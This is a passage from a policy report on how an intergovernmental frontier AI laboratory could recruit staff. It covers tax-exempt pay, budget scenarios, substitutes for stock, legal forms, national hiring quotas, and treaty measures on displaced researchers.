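Employees of intergovernmental organisations usually pay no national income tax on their salaries. One reason is that the host country would otherwise collect tax on money that other members contributed. Dividing an untaxed salary by one minus the tax rate gives the equivalent taxed salary.

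Juijn and colleagues allow €500,000 for each employee. If a fifth of that goes on pensions and insurance, the salary is €400,000. Someone at a company who pays 45 per cent of their income in tax would need to earn €400,000 ÷ 0.55, or about €727,000, to take home the same amount. The tax exemption is then worth about €327,000 a year to that person and costs the laboratory nothing. The host government forgoes the tax, but it would not have had that revenue anyway if the recruit comes from abroad.

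At a tax rate of 30 per cent the equivalent salary falls to €571,000, and a candidate with an offer in the United Arab Emirates, which has no personal income tax, would gain nothing from the exemption. Americans are harder to exempt because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, generally even when they work for an international organisation, so the United Nations reimburses its American staff. A laboratory that hoped to bring researchers back from California would have to budget for similar reimbursements or get the United States to waive the tax. It would also need a legal form that allows the tax exemption, and Juijn and colleagues left the choice of legal form for later work.

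Tax exemption helps the laboratory least in competing with stock, the hardest part of private pay to match. Many countries tax gains on shares more lightly than salary, so someone who has made a lot from stock may have paid much less than 45 per cent tax on it.

### The staff budget

Most descriptions of pay in the proposals are hard to test. The Centre for Future Generations asks only for competitive pay, Abecassis and colleagues ask only for substantial salaries, and MAGIC has no budget. Goldstein and Salib's promise of the highest pay does imply a benchmark, which, taken literally, is now an average of more than $1.28 million per employee.

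Juijn and colleagues give an amount that can be checked against the market, but they published it in 2024 and pay has changed a lot since. The table below changes only their staff costs and keeps the other €27 billion of their budget fixed. For simplicity, it counts a dollar as a euro. The €10 million salaries are an illustration, well above the seven-figure packages Kabir describes and far below Meta's largest reported offer.

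| Assumption | Staff cost over three years | Total budget | Staff share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 people at €500,000 a year (the 2024 plan) | €4.5 billion | €31.5 billion | 14% |
| 100 people at €10 million, 2,900 at €500,000 | €7.35 billion | €34.35 billion | 21% |
| 3,000 people at €706,000 untaxed (what €1.28 million leaves after 45% tax) | €6.4 billion | €33.4 billion | 19% |
| 3,000 people at €1.28 million | €11.5 billion | €38.5 billion | 30% |
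| 100 people at €10 million, 2,900 at €1.28 million | €14.2 billion | €41.2 billion | 34% |

Even the most expensive version adds less than a third to the total. In the original plan, the chips cost €13 billion, and the buildings, cooling and connections another €11.5 billion. A government that could raise €31.5 billion could probably raise €34 billion, although Juijn and colleagues already consider the original sum difficult and expect to need joint borrowing or private money.

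Matching Anthropic's average pay would cost €11.5 billion without a tax exemption and about €6.4 billion with one. The saving of roughly €5 billion is more than the staff budget in the 2024 plan, but it applies in full only to recruits who would otherwise pay 45 per cent in tax and whose own country respects the exemption.

Paying a hundred people €10 million a year each instead of €500,000 would add €2.85 billion to the laboratory's costs over three years. The laboratory would break even if those people got about 11 per cent more out of the €27 billion it spends on everything else. A method that halves the computing power needed for a given result would gain much more than that, though one badly planned training run could lose a good part of the gain. The higher pay is therefore defensible if the laboratory can identify the right hundred people, which is harder than finding the money. Meta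 still struggled even though it was willing to pay far more than €10 million.

### Why shares are hard to match

Employees usually receive shares in instalments over several years, a process called vesting. Anyone who leaves early gives up the shares that have not yet vested. A new employer therefore has to compensate a recruit for that loss as well as pay a salary.

A public laboratory's pay offer also has to compensate for the growth in share price that the recruit expects. Suppose a company grants an engineer shares worth $4 million, a quarter of which vest at the end of each of the next four years. If the share price rises by 30 per cent a year, the engineer receives about $8 million. If it stays flat, they receive $4 million, and if it drops by a quarter at once and stays there, $3 million. A laboratory that offers $5 million in cash over the same period pays more than the company in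 the last two cases, but about $3 million less in the first. The engineer's decision depends on which outcome they expect, and people who work at frontier AI companies tend to be optimistic about AI.

Experience has encouraged that optimism. Anthropic's share price at the listing was more than 28 times the $2.91 that its employees pay to exercise their options. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*, staff hired in 2023 will each hold stock worth nine figures and could sell up to $25 million of it on the first day. No public body could have matched this. At $100 million each, 45 such packages would use up the entire €4.5 billion that Juijn and colleagues set aside for 3,000 people.

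But the laboratory does not have to replace fortunes people have already made, because employees keep their vested shares when they leave. At Anthropic, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading, and Fore reports that a further 35 per cent becomes eligible for sale after the company announces its 2026 earnings. Some of them will then have more money than they can easily spend, and another million a year may matter less to them than the work. A laboratory that opened in 2027 could try to recruit them then. It would be competing with their own start-ups, philanthropy and early retirement, which a pay survey would not cover.

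New hires at Anthropic also stand to gain less from their shares than early ones did. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so another 28-fold rise would take it past $40 trillion, well above the yearly output of the American economy. Someone choosing today between a public laboratory and Anthropic is comparing a salary with shares in a very large company, which may still do well but cannot repeat the growth of its first five years. The chance of a 28-fold gain is now mostly at new start-ups, where employees are also much more likely to end up with nothing.

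A fall in AI companies' share prices would make cash more attractive, at least for a while, because recent hires who joined for the shares would hold packages worth less than when they signed. Anthropic's shares instead rose on their first day of trading. According to Faisal, they opened at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offer price, which lifted employees' average holding from about $44 million to $59 million. A long slump could make Anthropic's staff cheaper to hire, but companies can respond by granting more shares, and a public laboratory that waited for a slump would make its staffing depend on the stock market.

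If the laboratory were exclusive, the ban on frontier development elsewhere would remove much of the expected growth from the companies' shares, so researchers would give up less by leaving. The ban would also make thousands of employees and investors poorer, and they would probably oppose the treaty for that reason. If governments compensated them, the cost would fall on a separate budget and could exceed the cost of the laboratory itself.

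### Substitutes for shares

Higher salaries are the simplest substitute for stock. Recruits can compare them with other offers and don't have to guess what they will be worth. But salary that has already been paid gives nobody a reason to stay. Someone earning €3 million a year in cash can resign and lose only the pay for the months they don't work, whereas an employee with unvested stock may lose several years' worth of stock.

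Deferred bonuses deal with that problem. If a researcher would accept €3 million a year, the laboratory could instead pay €1 million a year plus €8 million at the end of the fourth year, for the same four-year total of €12 million. A researcher who left after three years would forfeit the €8 million. The incentive to stay ends once the bonus is paid, so the laboratory would have to start a new deferred bonus each year, as companies do with share awards. It could also make the bonus conditional on keeping secrets, which it cannot do with salary it has already paid.

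Recruits would need to trust governments to pay them four years later, possibly after an election or a budget crisis. CERN's history gives them some reason to hesitate. After the 2010 review, its member states let existing pensions fall behind the cost of living by up to 8 per cent, as part of a package to repair the pension fund. Evrard also lists a cut of about 10 per cent in payments to young researchers when a new graduate programme replaced the old fellowships. These savings may have been reasonable, and the staff took part in the talks that produced the pension package. But someone who leaves Anthropic for a promise of €8 million will want to know that no council can revise it. The member states could put the money in an independent trust when each person joins. Doing so for a hundred such people would tie up €800 million, more than 2 per cent of the planned budget, before anyone had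 earned it.

Profit shares would come closest to real stock, but a public laboratory may never make a profit, and others would have a claim on any it did make. Juijn and colleagues say that a laboratory financed by joint borrowing must be designed to pay for itself, and they would share its benefits among the governments and companies that took part. Paying staff a share of the profits would leave less money to repay the debt. Profit shares would also give researchers a reason to want models released early. That is a poor incentive at an institution meant to develop trustworthy AI, and it would be worse at MAGIC, which is supposed to stop whenever it cannot prove its models safe.

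The laboratory could instead link bonuses to the share prices of AI companies, as if its staff owned a small portfolio. Staff would then share in the industry's growth even if the laboratory sold nothing, and the member states could cover the risk by buying the actual shares. But researchers would benefit when their competitors succeeded. This would be hard to explain at a laboratory meant to provide an alternative to those companies, and it would be a clear conflict of interest at one that advised governments on regulating them.

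Prizes for particular results look cheap compared with the possible savings. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run of 2028 to cost $6.6 billion. A method that cut this by a tenth would save $660 million, and a $20 million prize would be 3 per cent of that saving. But large models are the work of many people, and if they expect a prize to go to whoever can prove they had the idea, they will be slower to tell each other about half-finished work. The laboratory would then lose the free exchange that was one of its reasons for putting everyone in the same building. Prizes for whole teams reduce this problem within teams but can leave it between them.

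Anthropic will also give staff other than the founders a special class of stock that has no economic rights but carries a vote on certain limited matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Member states could give the laboratory's researchers a comparable say, for example over publication rules or the choice of scientific director. This would not make up for several million euros, but it might matter to people who left a company because they disagreed with how it was run.

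Of these, fully funded deferred bonuses seem the best replacement for shares, because they reward staying and do not depend on sales. But they cannot offer the small chance of a fortune that shares do. The laboratory will probably lose the candidates who care about that chance, and should plan without them.

### The case against very high public pay

Voters might not accept salaries of €10 million from public money, even if the arithmetic supports them. A hundred such salaries would cost €1 billion a year, and each would be many times what any head of government in Europe earns. Ministers would have to defend them alongside cuts to other services, and an opposition party could promise to end them. The CERN council's refusal to close a 31 per cent gap suggests that governments resist raising pay even when the sums are modest and a rule supports the staff. Very unequal pay could also cause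 trouble inside the laboratory. An engineer paid €500,000 to keep the cluster running might reasonably ask why a colleague earns twenty times as much, and a principle of equal pay for equal work would oblige management to justify the difference.

Another objection is that such salaries attract people who care mainly about money, which also worries the companies that pay them. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei has expressed concern that AI workers are putting money before mission, and that Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Amodei has also warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes. Mercenary staff would be a greater risk to a public laboratory than to Anthropic. People who came for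 the money are more likely to leave for higher pay and take what they know with them.

Low pay filters out other people too. It favours those who are already rich, like the AI Security Institute's co-founder, who could give up a stake in Anthropic, and young people without children or a mortgage. It discourages a 40-year-old engineer with a family who cares about the mission but would have to give up most of the household's income, and who may also be the one who has kept a large training run going. Anthropic tries to judge motives separately from pay by asking candidates about worthless stock. A public laboratory can do the same through interviews and references, and by looking at what candidates have turned down.

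The political objection is stronger, and it applies mainly to the extreme salaries. Paying 3,000 people about €700,000 each, tax-free, would match the average Anthropic employee's take-home pay, as estimated from the company's reported spending. It would also cost less in total than the 2024 plan with a hundred people added at €10 million each. That is still a lot of public money per person, but no one would earn enough to become a political symbol. Governments that also wanted a few exceptional people could fix and publish their number and total cost in advance, and put most of each package into deferred bonuses that lapse if the person leaves. They would have to settle this before recruitment starts, because a scientist who resigns from OpenAI for a promised €5 million and then sees a parliament cut it to €1 million will tell the others who have offers.

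## Choosing a legal form and hiring rules

The laboratory's legal form affects whether governments can promise such packages, because it determines who employs the staff, whose pay rules apply and which nationalities are eligible.

### What each form allows

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with its own treaty. Such a body writes its own staff rules, so its members could agree on any salaries they liked, with the usual tax exemption. Staff often also have some immunity from prosecution, which complicates any law against leaks. But governments need time to negotiate and ratify a treaty. CERN's founders adopted their first resolution in December 1951, and the convention took effect in September 1954.

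A Joint Undertaking is an EU body set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to carry out research programmes. The Council, which represents the national governments, creates it by regulation, so national parliaments do not have to ratify anything. A single regulation set up nine in 2021. Countries, private bodies and international organisations can be members alongside the EU.

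A European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) is a simpler EU form for shared scientific facilities. Countries apply to the European Commission, which creates the consortium by decision. An ERIC generally employs people under the law of its host country, so it has some freedom over pay, but its staff get no general exemption from income tax. Only states and intergovernmental organisations can be members, and an ERIC may do only limited commercial work.

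Governments could also fund a nonprofit company under one country's law, like the Belgian chip research centre Imec. Such a company can hire anyone who can get a work permit, pay whatever its board approves and open within months. But its staff would pay normal income tax, and the other governments would depend on the host country's courts and parliament.

Under Forethought's plan to contract development out to an AI company, a treaty body would own the models, but the company's pay and hiring rules would still apply to the staff. Choosing the company would require two thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could block any candidate but would need allies to approve one.

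Contracting out would make very high salaries easier to defend, because the public accounts would show one large contract instead of a list of salaries. It would also give the member states little say over who works on the project. If they later changed contractor, they would keep the models and the intellectual property, but the staff would stay with the old contractor. Many staff would own shares in the contractor and would gain if it received the commercial rights to the models, which Forethought's draft treaty allows by a two-thirds vote.

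### The case for a Joint Undertaking

For its CERN for AI, the Centre for Future Generations commissioned a comparison of legal models from The Good Lobby, a nonprofit advocacy organisation. It covered six institutions or types of institution:

- CERN
- Euratom, the European atomic energy community
- the European Research Council, which funds academic research
- EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers for shared use
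- the ERIC
- Imec

The Centre had seven requirements. The laboratory must be free to hire from abroad at competitive salaries and able to start soon after someone formally proposes it. It must accept money from the Commission, member countries and companies, do commercial work as well as research, and share the benefits among its contributors. Governments must keep control despite the companies' involvement, and like-minded countries outside the EU must be able to join as full members.

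The Good Lobby found that a Joint Undertaking would fit best if its founders adapted it to the laboratory's needs. The form exists for partnerships between governments and companies, allows commercial work, and lets the governing board distribute profits to members. Countries outside the EU can take part, as the United Kingdom does in EuroHPC. The Centre adds that a Joint Undertaking, as an independent entity, could offer competitive pay, and that EuroHPC was operational ten months after it was proposed.

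The Centre rejects a treaty organisation as too slow, and the European Research Council because it cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with companies. It gives no reason against the ERIC or Imec. The ERIC is easy to rule out because companies cannot be members. A nonprofit like Imec is a stronger alternative, because it could meet the requirements on pay, hiring and speed at least as well as a Joint Undertaking. The main obstacle to a nonprofit is probably political, since governments may not want to put billions of euros into an organisation under another country's law.

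### How EuroHPC recruited in practice

EuroHPC's ten months covered only the creation of the legal body. The Commission runs a new Joint Undertaking until the undertaking can manage its own budget. Two Joint Undertakings that the Council founded in November 2021, for mobile networks and global health, took about two years to reach that point, according to the European Court of Auditors. Adding those two years to EuroHPC's ten months gives nearly three years, about as long as CERN's founders needed to get from their first resolution to a treaty in force. The Commission can start some of the work in the meantime, but CERN's founders also had a provisional organisation while they waited for ratification.

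In 2021 the European Commission granted EuroHPC 39 extra posts, to bring it to 54 staff, so that it could manage about €7 billion. It was supposed to fill them by the end of 2023, but the European Court of Auditors found that it had recruited only 21 people by then, bringing its staff to 36. A year later it had 40 staff, and 14 of the extra posts were still vacant. At that rate, filling them would take another three and a half years. In 2024 the Council also made EuroHPC responsible for the AI Factories, and EuroHPC cancelled or postponed other investments to free up resources for them. The Commission has since proposed adding the Gigafactories.

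EuroHPC told the auditors that the shortfall arose because it had few administrative staff and the specialists it needed were rare. Any new organisation could have the same difficulty, because it needs staff to recruit staff. The Centre for Future Generations instead blames an unclear division of responsibilities at EuroHPC, and wants the founding rules to specify which hiring decisions belong to the board and which to the director. The advice is sensible, but the audit passage the Centre cites does not mention unclear responsibilities.

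The auditors also criticised how EuroHPC chose its candidates. A selection committee had shortlisted only the people it considered closest to the profile, although others met the essential requirements. It had not agreed beforehand how to score them and kept poor records of its reasons. The European Court of Auditors concluded that this put equal treatment at risk, and EuroHPC introduced a scoring grid in 2024. This is a reasonable safeguard for most public jobs. But companies often recruit leading researchers by approaching them directly, and a Joint Undertaking that did the same would have to explain to its auditors why it had not considered everyone else.

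The audits also give reason to doubt that a Joint Undertaking could offer competitive pay. The Centre for Future Generations writes that earlier Joint Undertakings chose their restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements voluntarily. According to the European Court of Auditors, however, Joint Undertakings contribute to the EU pension scheme under the Staff Regulations, the same rules that set the pay grades of EU officials. A Commission office administers their salaries, and the Commission makes the final decision on their resources. The founding regulation for an AI laboratory could depart from these rules, but governments would first have to agree on the exceptions, and the form would probably lose some of the speed that makes it attractive. In a later submission on RAISE, the Centre for Future Generations again suggested a Joint Undertaking as a way to offer competitive wages.

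Recruitment is possible under this legal form, since the global health body had filled all its planned posts by the end of 2024, though it had only 25 staff. EuroHPC needed more people, with rarer skills, and did not recruit enough of them. An AI laboratory of 3,000 would have to recruit far more people with such skills.

EuroHPC has had even less success with private money. By the end of 2024 its private members had contributed €2.8 million of a targeted €900 million, according to the European Court of Auditors. This is mainly because its financing rules bar them from investing in supercomputers and AI Factories. Founders of a new laboratory could write better rules, but they should not count on the legal form to bring in companies' money.

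### National shares of posts

Governments that pay for a shared laboratory usually want their own citizens to work there. CERN measures each country's representation by its "personnel return", which is its share of the staff divided by its share of the budget. A return of 1 means the two shares match. The figures below are from Evrard's (2025) slides, *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*.

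| Country | Return in 2020 | Return in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| Greece | 1.92 | 2.61 |
| Switzerland | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| Italy | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Spain | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Netherlands | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Denmark | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Germany pays about 20 per cent of CERN's budget and supplies 6 per cent of its staff. Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark together pay almost half the budget, and all six have low returns. Evrard quotes a warning from CERN's Director-General that several under-represented countries had openly linked their support for a planned new collider, and for CERN's future in general, to better returns. They had done so in CERN's Council and Finance Committee.

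France and Switzerland have an advantage because CERN lies on their border. In most of the six countries with low returns, engineers earn good salaries. In a survey of people from under-represented countries, respondents wanted CERN to review its pay, grant permanent contracts sooner and give more help with housing. CERN's Staff Association thinks better pay is the best remedy. The association has an interest in higher pay, but the survey gives its view some support.

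CERN has no formal quotas. Its staff rules require the Director-General to appoint people of the highest competence and, subject to that, to strive for a fair distribution of nationalities. Under a newer policy called "Conscious Hiring", the finalists for a post must include people from under-represented countries, and at most half of the candidates invited may come from over-represented ones. As of September 2025, it was too early to judge the results, according to Evrard.

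Even this mild rule can conflict with hiring the best candidate. Suppose a panel can invite eight people, and six of the eight strongest applicants come from over-represented countries. The panel has to replace two of those six with weaker applicants. That does little harm if the ninth and tenth applicants are nearly as good, as they often will be for a junior engineering post. But if only six applicants for head of infrastructure have run a very large cluster, and all six come from over-represented countries, the panel has to replace two of them with people who have never run one.

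A strict quota would go much further. The six countries supply about 17 per cent of CERN's staff and pay about 46 per cent of its budget. In an AI laboratory of 3,000 people with the same proportions, matching posts to payments would raise their share from 510 posts to 1,380. Recruiters would have to give nationals of these countries 870 posts that would otherwise have gone to people from elsewhere. If the quotas covered every post, the laboratory could hire only nationals of its member states, so a European laboratory could not hire American, Chinese or Indian researchers.

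Still, governments have a fair case for some balance of nationalities among staff. Returning staff take useful skills home, and a German minister will find it hard to defend paying a fifth of the budget for 6 per cent of the jobs. Losing Germany's contribution would harm most laboratories more than hiring the ninth-best applicant for an ordinary post. It would therefore make sense to balance nationalities in junior posts, where many applicants are qualified, and to exempt the leadership and the rarest specialists. Countries that still had too few staff could receive outside research contracts or host a data centre instead.

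### The EU AI Office's search for a scientist

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI Act, had trouble filling the post of lead scientific adviser, who was to guide its work on general-purpose AI, especially the testing of models. When the Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80, according to Euronews (2024).

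The Commission first looked for the adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that an official was unlikely to have the necessary credentials and warned that the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. The internal search failed, and the Commission opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*.

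The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reports that it had not appointed anyone by the following May and preferred a candidate from a European country. In 2023, the Commission had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after a political backlash, including criticism from French President Emmanuel Macron. The Commission had pointed out that EU rules allow it to hire people from outside the EU under certain conditions. Member states could therefore refuse to accept an American whom a laboratory had the legal right to hire.

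When the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the EU AI Office had no lead scientific adviser. That post was still empty in December, when the Office appointed a head of AI safety, a role that had been vacant since June 2024. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the new head has two decades of experience in digital policy.

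The Commission has since chosen Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. It lists him under Italy on its panel of scientific experts, so it got the European it wanted, although he works at a university outside the EU. The post had stayed empty for at least a year after the advertisement closed. Nobody has published the applications, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay came from the preference for a European and how much from pay or a shortage of good candidates.

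The Centre for Future Generations contrasts the Office with Britain's AI Security Institute, which it says quickly overcame bureaucratic obstacles. It also notes that ARIA recruited its chief executive from the United States. Both British bodies answer to a single government, which can make exceptions to its own hiring rules without consulting anyone else. An intergovernmental laboratory would need its founding agreement to grant that freedom, for example through a clause that lets the director appoint a fixed number of senior staff of any nationality without the member states' approval.

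## What member states would have to do to help recruitment

Even a director who can appoint anyone depends on governments, because only they can issue visas, order companies to stop training large models, or make it a crime to do the same work abroad. The proposals contain few duties of this kind. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, the states in MAGIC would enforce the ban on large training runs, control chip exports and check each other's compliance. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would contribute money or "in-kind services or products". Neither text obliges a state to help find staff.

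### Making it easier to join

The least demanding duty on member states would be to remove practical obstacles. A recruit from India needs a visa, and their partner needs a work permit. Someone who has paid into a national pension for fifteen years will want to transfer the entitlement. Host countries often promise visas in their agreements with international organisations, and new EU officials can transfer their pension rights. Founders could copy both arrangements with little difficulty.

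Governments could also lend people to the laboratory and guarantee them their old jobs afterwards. Abecassis and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that members might contribute talent alongside money, data and computing power and receive rights to the models in proportion. This would give ministries a reason to release good people, but the members would have to agree on what each person is worth. If every loaned employee counted as €500,000 a year, a government could send three of its weaker staff, claim credit for €1.5 million a year and keep the engineer the laboratory had asked for. The laboratory would therefore need the right to refuse candidates. Governments could more easily promise a right of return to someone from a ministry or a public university than to an employee of OpenAI, whose old job might be illegal once an exclusive laboratory opened.

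Britain's mission to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, worked much like such a loan. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain largely stopped trying to build a bomb at home and sent its specialists to join the Americans. About two dozen went to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and others went to sites such as Berkeley. They were a small part of the project, which had 130,000 people at its peak by Hausenloy and colleagues' count. But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later called their help essential to its work. James Chadwick, the head of the mission, chose people by name, and the government rushed to give one of them, the Austrian refugee Otto Frisch, citizenship so that he could go. People could refuse or leave. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, declined to take part, and Joseph Rotblat left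 Los Alamos in late 1944.

Britain gained most from the arrangement after the war. The US Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb, first tested in 1952, partly from what its returning scientists remembered. (One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had also been spying for the Soviet Union.) A loan with a right of return is therefore attractive to a member state because its scientists bring knowledge home, which is also why it is risky for a laboratory trying to keep its insights. We can learn little about pay from the mission, because no company was offering atomic physicists millions in 1943.

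Member states could easily imitate Chadwick's personal approach. Abecassis and colleagues want countries to "call home" their researchers but do not say who would contact them. A minister or a respected scientist could do so individually, provided that researchers lose nothing by refusing.

Some recruits would also need a release from non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival for a time after they leave. California does not enforce these clauses, but Business Insider reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had to wait up to a year. A government could cancel the clauses by law for anyone joining the laboratory, perhaps with compensation for the employer. This would be an awkward request for MAGIC to make, since it would impose non-compete clauses on its own scientists.

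### Recruiting by prohibition

Closing rival projects is a much heavier duty, and every exclusive laboratory depends on it. Once these projects are banned, a company's training team can no longer lawfully do its main job. Its members can apply to the laboratory, move to AI work that is still legal, leave the field, or look for a country without the ban.

The number of applicants will depend partly on how much AI research companies can still legally do. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) describes two compute thresholds for MAGIC. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher threshold, but companies could continue under regulation between the two. Forethought's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the 10^24 suggested for MAGIC. Under the treaty, a member could exceed the limit with the project's approval if inspectors could verify that the model could not automate much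 AI research. Companies in member states could then keep many well-paid research jobs, so fewer people would need new work.

A strict ban has the opposite problem, because it may displace far more people than the laboratory can employ. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI. The count ranges from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes all software engineers. Suppose the number is 20,000 and the laboratory has the 3,000 posts planned for CERN for AI. Even if every post went to one of these researchers, 17,000 would have to do something else, and they would still know how to train large models.

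Some of the 17,000 would have applied and failed. MAGIC would consider conflicts of interest, security checks and the balance of nationalities as well as expertise. It could reject an excellent researcher for reasons unrelated to their ability, and the ban would then stop that person from doing the same work at home. The burden could also fall unevenly on countries. Miotti expects MAGIC to house scientists from all signatory states, but Hausenloy and colleagues think security may require a smaller group, with some members enforcing the ban without access to the internal research. Those members would close their own frontier projects and might get few of the new jobs.

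### Why displaced researchers might leave

The most detailed plans for dealing with such people come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which does not want a shared frontier laboratory and wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Its staff set out how in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026; David Abecassis, not the Adrien Abecassis of the *Blueprint*). The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted large training runs and research on better methods, potentially for decades. An exclusive laboratory would need similar restrictions on everyone outside it.

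MIRI calls the movement of researchers to non-member states "talent flight". It fears that even a few of them could greatly strengthen a project there, because so few people can advance frontier AI. In a 2025 interview cited alongside *Article IX* of MIRI's draft treaty, David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Displaced researchers might leave because a foreign company offered more money, because the laboratory had turned them down, or because they thought the ban was wrong. Waiting for the ban to end would be a poor option under *A Narrow Path*, which proposes controls on superintelligence lasting twenty years, a large part of a researcher's career.

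Making the research a crime would deter most people. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its level before the ban, but calls the figure speculative. If there were 20,000 researchers beforehand, the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 would still be working full time. Even the lower number is above Luan's 150, although the people who defied a ban might not be the ones he had in mind.

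How much researchers could achieve abroad would depend on their access to chips. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations took fewer than the equivalent of eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Eight cost roughly $250,000 at 2025 prices, so a small group abroad could keep developing new methods. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and a country would still need a big cluster to find out which methods were useful and train a frontier model with them. MIRI therefore relies more on keeping chips from non-members than on keeping people at home. That would work much better if China joined the coalition, since China is building its own supply of chips.

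AI may also make talent flight less important. If models do most of the research by the time a treaty takes effect, as Scher thinks possible, a copied model could be a greater loss than a departing scientist.

### Interviews and monitoring under Article IX

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each state to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against development in non-member states. Under Article IX, each state would have an agency that kept in touch with people working close to the banned areas, explained the rules to them and punished violations. An international agency could interview anyone who had worked on a banned topic or now worked near one, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.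 The draft lists these as possible methods, but states would have to help with any that the international agency adopted.

Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher also suggests harsher measures, in which intelligence agencies might look through financial records for signs of secret hiring, or run sting operations that offer researchers work on an illegal project. Stings could harm lawful recruitment, because a researcher who had heard of one might ignore a discreet approach from the laboratory itself.

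Monitoring could also encourage the departures it is supposed to detect. Governments would probably negotiate the treaty in public for a year or more. Before it took effect, anyone who disliked having to report their whereabouts could move to a non-member state, which would have no duty to help find them.

### Paying people to stay

MIRI would also offer former AI developers funded places in safer research, which would make it more expensive for other countries to hire them. The main precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in Moscow in 1994 with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research when their own institutes could barely pay them. Tens of thousands of people took part. Russia later withdrew, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

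The best evidence on this kind of programme is mildly encouraging. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The grants may have changed their minds, but scientists who preferred to work with the West may also have been more likely to apply. The answers are also only a rough guide to who would actually accept such a job.

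American auditors were more critical of a similar programme run by the Department of Energy. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined 97 of the programme's projects, involving about 6,450 scientists, and found that more than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at ten nuclear and biological institutes also said that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. An AI programme could go wrong in the same way if it paid universities by headcount, because they would have an incentive to list ordinary software engineers as frontier researchers.

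It would also cost much more per person. Supporting 10,000 researchers at Anthropic's average of $1.28 million a year would cost $12.8 billion annually. A strict ban would lower what they could earn elsewhere, so most might accept much less. At $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion. The few researchers the programme most needs to keep would be the hardest to retain at that salary, because they would have large offers from abroad.

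### Forbidding citizens to work elsewhere

Some proposals would even restrict what people do abroad. Under MIRI's plan, citizens and companies of member states could not fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved to a non-member state to evade the rules would risk arrest, and governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries. Forethought mentions a ban on working abroad only as a threat. Countries with essential parts of the chip industry could warn the United States that they would forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects unless it joined an international one. Forethought admits that such demands are far from today's politics, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

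The United States did something similar for chips in October 2022, when it barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Chinese companies soon began to lose American engineers. The rule made one kind of job abroad illegal but still let people move abroad. Those who wanted to keep their right to live and work in America had a strong reason to obey.

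China has reportedly restricted travel by some people who work in AI. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. These press accounts often rely on unnamed sources and do not show how many people the limits affect, but they suggest a move from advice to outright bans in particular cases.

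### What the law allows

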